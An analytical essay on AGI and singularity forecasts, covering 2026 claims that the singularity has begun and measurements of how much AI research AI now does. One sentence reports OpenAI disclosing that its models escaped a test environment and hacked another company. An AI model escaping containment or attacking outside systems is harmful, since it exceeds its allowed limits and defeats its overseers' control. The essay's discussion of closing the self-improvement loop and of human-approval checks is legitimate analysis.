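Forecasting sites must define events precisely to settle their questions. On Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast, a question about general AI requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. A system that outdid every scientist but could not control a robot would not qualify. Some prediction markets have instead let people bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI, which depends partly on what the company chooses to say.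 In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, one question was when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a median chance of 20.5 percent that he would do so by 2050, and the dozen or so experts who answered gave 45.5 percent.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual observers and finds that nearly all the changes in 2025 were towards later dates, while every change between January and April 2026 was towards an earlier one. A forecaster who expects next year's news to bring their date forward should bring it forward now, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that people are reacting too slowly. But these observers all follow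 the same news, so when twenty of them change their minds in the same month, they may all be reacting to a single surprise.

### The record of AI forecasts

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 study, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. More than a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, put it 15 to 25 years ahead. They found no sign that, as some critics had suspected, people tended to choose a date just before their own expected death.

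People often cite the study for its finding that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Katja Grace later discovered that this finding came from misreading a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. Predictors' tendency to place the event at the same comfortable distance in the future is still a good reason for suspicion. The many failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because only predictions with early dates have had time to fail.

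On shorter-term questions about AI, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a coding benchmark on which, soon after the survey closed, AI reached the level that the median expert had forecast for 2030.

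Mathematics produced the largest errors. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. The survey was run again in 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ* on survey methods). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median date in that round was about 2054, whereas AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) came closer, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040.

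Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had expected AI to reach 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected, but it had reached 94 percent by September. He thinks his main mistake was assuming that progress would slow towards its pre-2024 pace. Company leaders' forecasts were closer than most, though events they predicted within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

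The panel may still be making this mistake. In spring 2026, when the best AI agent could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent reliability, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when agents would complete eight-hour tasks equally reliably. That increase is 2.4 doublings, which would take about ten months at METR's faster pace and seventeen at its slower one. The median expert said 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, so they no longer expected slower progress than the experts did.

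The forecasters who underestimated what AI could do in tests mostly expected it to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd says they were right about that. A singularity also depends on what happens outside tests, so their underestimates do not show that forecasts of a singularity are also too late.

### Why one event cannot test a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. If they make a hundred such forecasts about unrelated events, around twenty should come true, and the number would usually fall between 12 and 28. If fifty came true, we would know the forecaster was poorly calibrated. But there will be at most one first singularity, and if it happens in a decade to which someone gave a 20 percent chance, that person may still have been perfectly calibrated.

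A single event is still some evidence. If one person gave it a 60 percent chance and another gave it 20, its occurrence favours the first by three to one. But one result, like one forecast of rain, cannot separate skill from luck. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that in about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both predicted AGI in the late 2020s, while a detailed 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra had a median of 2050. If AGI arrives in 2029, the older forecasts will have been closer, but this will not prove that their method was better.

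*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes experts' lack of a track record on AGI as the most important weakness of expert surveys. Experts can have a track record on other questions, but one can only guess whether it carries over to AGI.

### Scoring events on the way

A partial remedy is to have forecasters predict nearer events that their long-run view implies, then score those predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for their own scenario, which described how AI might go from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace in 2025. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75 percent.

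The scenario came out in April 2025, and its transition begins about 21 months later. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. These dates assume that the rest of the scenario will be late in the same proportion as its first year. But the first year involved better scores and larger data centres, while the later stages involve machines taking over research, which has no record to measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the transition further unless automation made up for it.

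To help decide between rival views, nearer events also have to be ones on which those views disagree. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey of forecasts for 2025, in which the combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. The median respondent expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected it by then scored about the same as people who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil, for example, can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much effect better scores will have on the world.

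A more useful test would cover the steps between benchmarks and a singularity. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested watching for the point at which AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive. Forecasters who expect a runaway should predict that this will come soon and that progress will then speed up sharply, while those who expect bottlenecks should predict that it will come late or that progress will speed up by much less than ten times. If both groups recorded their probabilities beforehand, the result would give some evidence about their long-run forecasts years before either predicted date.

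## Whether the singularity has already begun

In 2026, several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity had already begun, though they did not all mean the same thing. Two of the companies have also published figures on how much of their research AI does, which outsiders can compare with these claims.

### Who announced it

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, was early to say that the singularity had begun. In the first days of January he wrote on X, "We have entered the Singularity." He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had done more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Musk did not define the word, but the exchange was about how much one person could suddenly get done. That is closer to the idea of the singularity as very fast change than as the arrival of a greater mind or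 a runaway process.

Altman followed in July, saying on the podcast *Relentless* that "we're now, like, in the singularity", a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Max Zahn, ABC News, 2026) interprets this as meaning that AI could now improve itself. Sanders reports that on another podcast, released on 6 December, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He had already put us past the event horizon in "The Gentle Singularity", so in eighteen months he has given three different accounts of where the world stands.

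He probably uses the word loosely in conversation. The December version best fits the rest of what he said that day, because he described full recursive self-improvement as a button nobody had yet pushed. He was not very confident that pushing it would go well.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful announcement, in his Per Jacobsson lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. "The singularity is here," he wrote in the text of the lecture, which he published two days later in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and said that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". But his announcement is partly a forecast, because he expected the consequence he considered most important, a faster pace for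 science as a whole, "in the coming years".

Clark also quoted a sentence by Vinge that begins with greater-than-human intelligence driving progress. The lecture makes a weaker claim, that AI can extend human labour and automate parts of it. In *Import AI 455*, published in May, Clark had estimated a chance of 60 percent or more that an AI system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028, though he did not expect one in 2026. He thought this step would lead into a future almost impossible to forecast. If the singularity means a closed loop of self-improvement, or the failure of prediction, Clark's May estimate puts it later than his October lecture does.

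All three men have money and reputations invested in AI companies, which find it easier to attract investors and staff if people believe their products are changing history. Self-interest does not fully explain such announcements, since they also encourage governments to intervene, and both Altman and Clark argue for some restraint. Clark described himself as a narrator of events in AI who also helps bring them about.

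### A mind beyond the human

Vinge's singularity requires a greater-than-human intelligence, and the best evidence for one comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Li and colleagues explain that the result concerns a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, whose flow can reach a singular point in finite time. OpenAI followed with 722 manuscripts in October. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks proofs step by step, certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

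Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so on this problem Alpöge and Claude together did better than everyone before them. It is less clear how much of that was due to Claude. In "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, but the same companies' systems are still uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of the checks on training runs that researchers give them but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Proofs also suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them, which it cannot do for a choice of research direction.

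By Good's standard, then, a greater-than-human mind does not yet exist. Vinge's wording is looser. It requires greater-than-human intelligence to drive progress, which arguably now happens in parts of mathematics, so there is a reasonable case that the singularity has begun in that field. Extending the claim to human affairs requires evidence of something similar in other fields, above all AI research, because faster AI research would speed up progress in everything AI can do.

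### How much AI research AI does

Fortune (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI models designing and building the next generation "with little human intervention". In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to measure how much intervention remains. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels of self-driving for cars. At AL0, the lowest level, AI takes no part. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it does the whole task with no human involvement.

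The Chinese technology site's article IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company arrived at its figures. Staff took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI did. For August, the results were:

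- Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development, compared with less than 1 percent in February.
- More than 90 percent of the work was at least at the level of collaboration between people and AI.
- Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is very fast. Claude may grade its own work too generously, but the trend still holds if it is equally generous every month. A newer grader might have different standards. The index weights tasks by human working time, so if Claude took over 26 percent of the work entirely and left the rest unchanged, staff would get through only 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much as before. Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and Claude share.

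OpenAI measures running time instead. *Research acceleration* (2026), its report dated 6 September, adds up the hours that coding agents ran across the research organisation and counts every eight hours as one workday. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

The 3.1 figure counts the time agents spend running, so it does not mean that OpenAI had gained three extra researchers for each one it employed. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds something useful, and ten agents running side by side for an hour count as more than a full day. Li and colleagues caution that agent-workdays are not an estimate of effective research effort, which is the quantity the growth equations need. OpenAI is careful about this in its report, but it also repeats the figure in a text about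 why customers will find more work worth paying AI to do. This is a good reason to look for measures of what the agents achieve.

OpenAI published some in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), daily running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, and the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The share of tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in had also risen:

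| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers decide which tasks to give the agents, and the mix of tasks changed during those months, so the researchers may have become better at choosing tasks while the agents also improved. Even in October, agents left alone failed at most of the tasks in both groups.

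Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these data undermine the popular forecasts. If METR's benchmark trend is extended to September, agents would complete tasks of about 26.7 hours with 80 percent reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that this is 133 times as long as the tasks agents could do equally reliably inside OpenAI, and 177 times as long as those at Google. Those ratios imply tasks of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

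Naam is right that real work is much messier than benchmarks, but a gap of this size probably has other causes too. If more than one request in five is impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil, no agent can reach 80 percent, however short the task. Researchers also have little reason to keep giving agents only tasks they know the agents can do. OpenAI's own figures show rapid improvement, and Naam's ratios are weaker evidence against that than against using benchmark horizons to describe daily work.

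### What people still do

According to OpenAI's September report, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's chief executive said in July that we were in the singularity, but the company does not expect to automate its own researchers' job for more than a year. It believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

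The remaining human part seems to be shrinking. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", and they credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But The Rundown AI reports that they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If AI systems regularly supply the ideas as well as the code, the best remaining reason for calling the loop open will be that people approve the results.

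In the same report, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But such answers can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer with them. The tools are much better now, but people may not have become any better at judging their own speed.

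### Whether AI research has become faster

METR sent staff to Anthropic to investigate the pace of research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The team used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth over the previous nineteen months.

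The main estimate was that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

This is much better evidence than running time because it concerns results and comes from outsiders, but it has two serious weaknesses. METR could not run a controlled experiment, so it had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than other causes, such as computing power. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors, so readers cannot check the reasoning.

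Even if the figure of 1.9 is accurate, it does not show that a runaway has begun. If AI tools doubled the pace of research and then had no further effect, progress would continue exponentially at the new rate, as it might after any excellent new tool. In a runaway, the faster research has to produce tools that raise the pace again. A single measurement of the pace, averaged over a year, cannot distinguish the two cases.

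### A break in the economy

If the singularity is a new growth mode like those Hanson describes, it has not begun. An economy that doubles every three months grows by 26 percent a month. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent in total, or about 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. He describes the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

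Most of Furman's 0.6 percent is not evidence of a singularity, because spending the same money on railways would also raise a country's output while they were being built. The feedback that Nordhaus looked for requires AI to make the rest of the economy more productive, and the evidence that it does is weak.

Believers can fairly reply that GDP figures do not rule out a runaway in AI research, because national statistics would be slow to show one confined to a few companies. But this is a poor defence of Clark's wider definition, in which science as a whole speeds up. Sanders mentions rentosertib, a drug for lung disease that Insilico Medicine created with generative AI. AI may have shortened the search for the drug, but patients do not respond to it any faster. The company dosed the first patient in its new trial in September and expects to enrol 320 people over 52 weeks.

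### A failure of prediction

Forecasters made large errors about AI in 2026, especially in mathematics, where results came decades earlier than they expected. This gives some support to the view that the old models have stopped working. But prediction got worse only in some fields. Most forecasters were roughly right about jobs and output, and OpenAI met a goal for September 2026 that it had announced the previous autumn.

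Altman said in December that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. He also found it hard to tell whether much smarter models could do the equivalent of a hundred years' work or a thousand. A prediction horizon of less than three years may not be unusual, since few people in 2019 could have made a confident prediction about 2022 either. To show that the horizon is shrinking, one would have to compare the errors of forecasts made equally far ahead, such as how far two-year forecasts missed in 2018, 2022 and 2026. Errors that grew steadily across many subjects would be evidence for Vinge's event, but a few large misses in mathematics could just mean that forecasters had misunderstood that field.

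### How long it takes to notice an acceleration

Someone inside a runaway might not be able to tell for much of its course. Even the ideal observer whom Li and colleagues imagine needs about 29 improvements of 10 percent to recognise one. That observer has to decide between steady progress, where the average wait for an improvement never changes, and accelerating progress, where each improvement multiplies the arrival rate by e^ℓ. Here

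ℓ = (λ − β) ln(1 + h)

and h is the size of an improvement. With λ − β = 0.39 and improvements of 10 percent, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or about 0.037. Each wait is then only about 3.6 percent shorter on average than the one before, while individual waits vary by chance far more than that.

The signal builds up slowly and then quickly. After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has moved by kℓ, and the information in the next wait is proportional to the square of this shift. Added up over n improvements, the information grows roughly as ℓ²n³, so the number needed is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For small ℓ, the full formula is

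n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

where z depends on how often the observer is willing to be wrong. If the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a real acceleration, z is 1.645. The first factor is then 3.19 and the second is 8.98, which gives about 29 improvements. An exact calculation gives 30. By then, progress is about three times as fast as it was at the start.

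The size of the improvements makes a great difference:

| Each improvement raises ability by | Improvements needed | Average time to observe them | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer can tell what is happening with most of the time still to go if progress consists of many small steps, but only about nine days before the model's singular point if it consists of a few tenfold jumps.

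Real observers are in a worse position because they do not know how fast improvements would have arrived under steady progress and must estimate it from the same data. Li and colleagues think, but have not proved, that this would require about 1.59 times as many improvements. For improvements of 10 percent, that means about 48 instead of 30, with an average of less than three months left before the singularity. Observers also do not know how strong an acceleration to look for. If ℓ could be arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed amount of data is enough to rule out acceleration.

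The ideal observer also knows when the acceleration would have started and decides only once, whereas people who follow AI check again whenever a model comes out. Twelve independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 46 percent of the time. Outsiders also see only finished models, each of which may combine dozens of improvements with a large increase in computing power. In a July note, METR (2026) called acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric" because nobody can observe it until a model has the capabilities.

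The mathematical limit applies to an observer who knows only when improvements arrived. Someone who can also see how companies produce them, and how much of that work still needs people, might recognise runaway improvement earlier.

### What a checkable claim would look like

Anthropic's experience shows why the criterion needs care. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version described an overall speed-up above that factor as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early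 warning threshold.

When the confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can say whether the speed-up has passed 2. A company that sets such a threshold should therefore decide in advance what to do if the interval includes the threshold, and who makes the judgement.

It would help to use several measures with different faults. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen, and stress that none is sufficient alone. Five of them bear directly on whether the loop has closed:

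| What to measure | Sign that the loop is closing | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research by AI alone, compared with people and AI together | People no longer improve the result | The tasks may be tidier than real research |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | It falls faster and faster | Larger experiments could have the same effect |
| How researchers spend their time | They stop choosing and interpreting experiments | They may be doing new work that AI created |
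| Spending on computing as a share of research costs | It approaches 100 percent | Chips may simply have become more expensive |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | The list includes starting large training runs | A company may be careless, or may keep approval as a formality |

The comparison between AI alone and mixed teams is probably the most informative, since it tests whether people are still contributing anything. However, it would require companies to take skilled researchers away from their work. By contrast, companies already have spending figures and could report them almost immediately.

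Observers need to follow the pace of research over several rounds to distinguish a runaway from a single speed-up. Suppose the computing power needed for a given result now halves every 4.5 months. If AI doubles the pace of research once, each later halving takes 2.25 months, and three take less than seven months. In the earlier example of a runaway, with a returns ratio of 1.39, the first three halvings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, about ten and a half in total. The single speed-up looks more dramatic at first, but only in the runaway does each halving take about three-quarters as long as the one before. Anyone claiming that self-improvement has begun should therefore predict that halving times will keep shrinking in this way, rather than that progress will be fast.

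A checkable claim might have two parts. The first is that by the end of 2028, AI systems will choose, run and interpret the experiments behind a leading model without human help. The second is that the computing power needed for a fixed set of results will then halve three times in a row, each time at least 15 percent faster than the last, after correcting for growth in the computing power used for experiments. Outside evaluators would need to see the data and publish the figures that decide the question. The dates and percentages are debatable, but whoever makes the claim has to choose them beforehand.

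Other meanings of "singularity" need other tests. Someone who expects a new growth mode could name a rate, such as world output rising by 15 percent in a year. Clark's prediction about science is harder to score because there is no agreed measure of how fast science advances, and a count of papers could rise just because AI systems wrote more of them. He could instead choose several results that matter outside the laboratory and say how much faster he expects them to improve by 2030. Examples include the number of new drugs that pass final trials each year and the cost of storing a unit of electricity.
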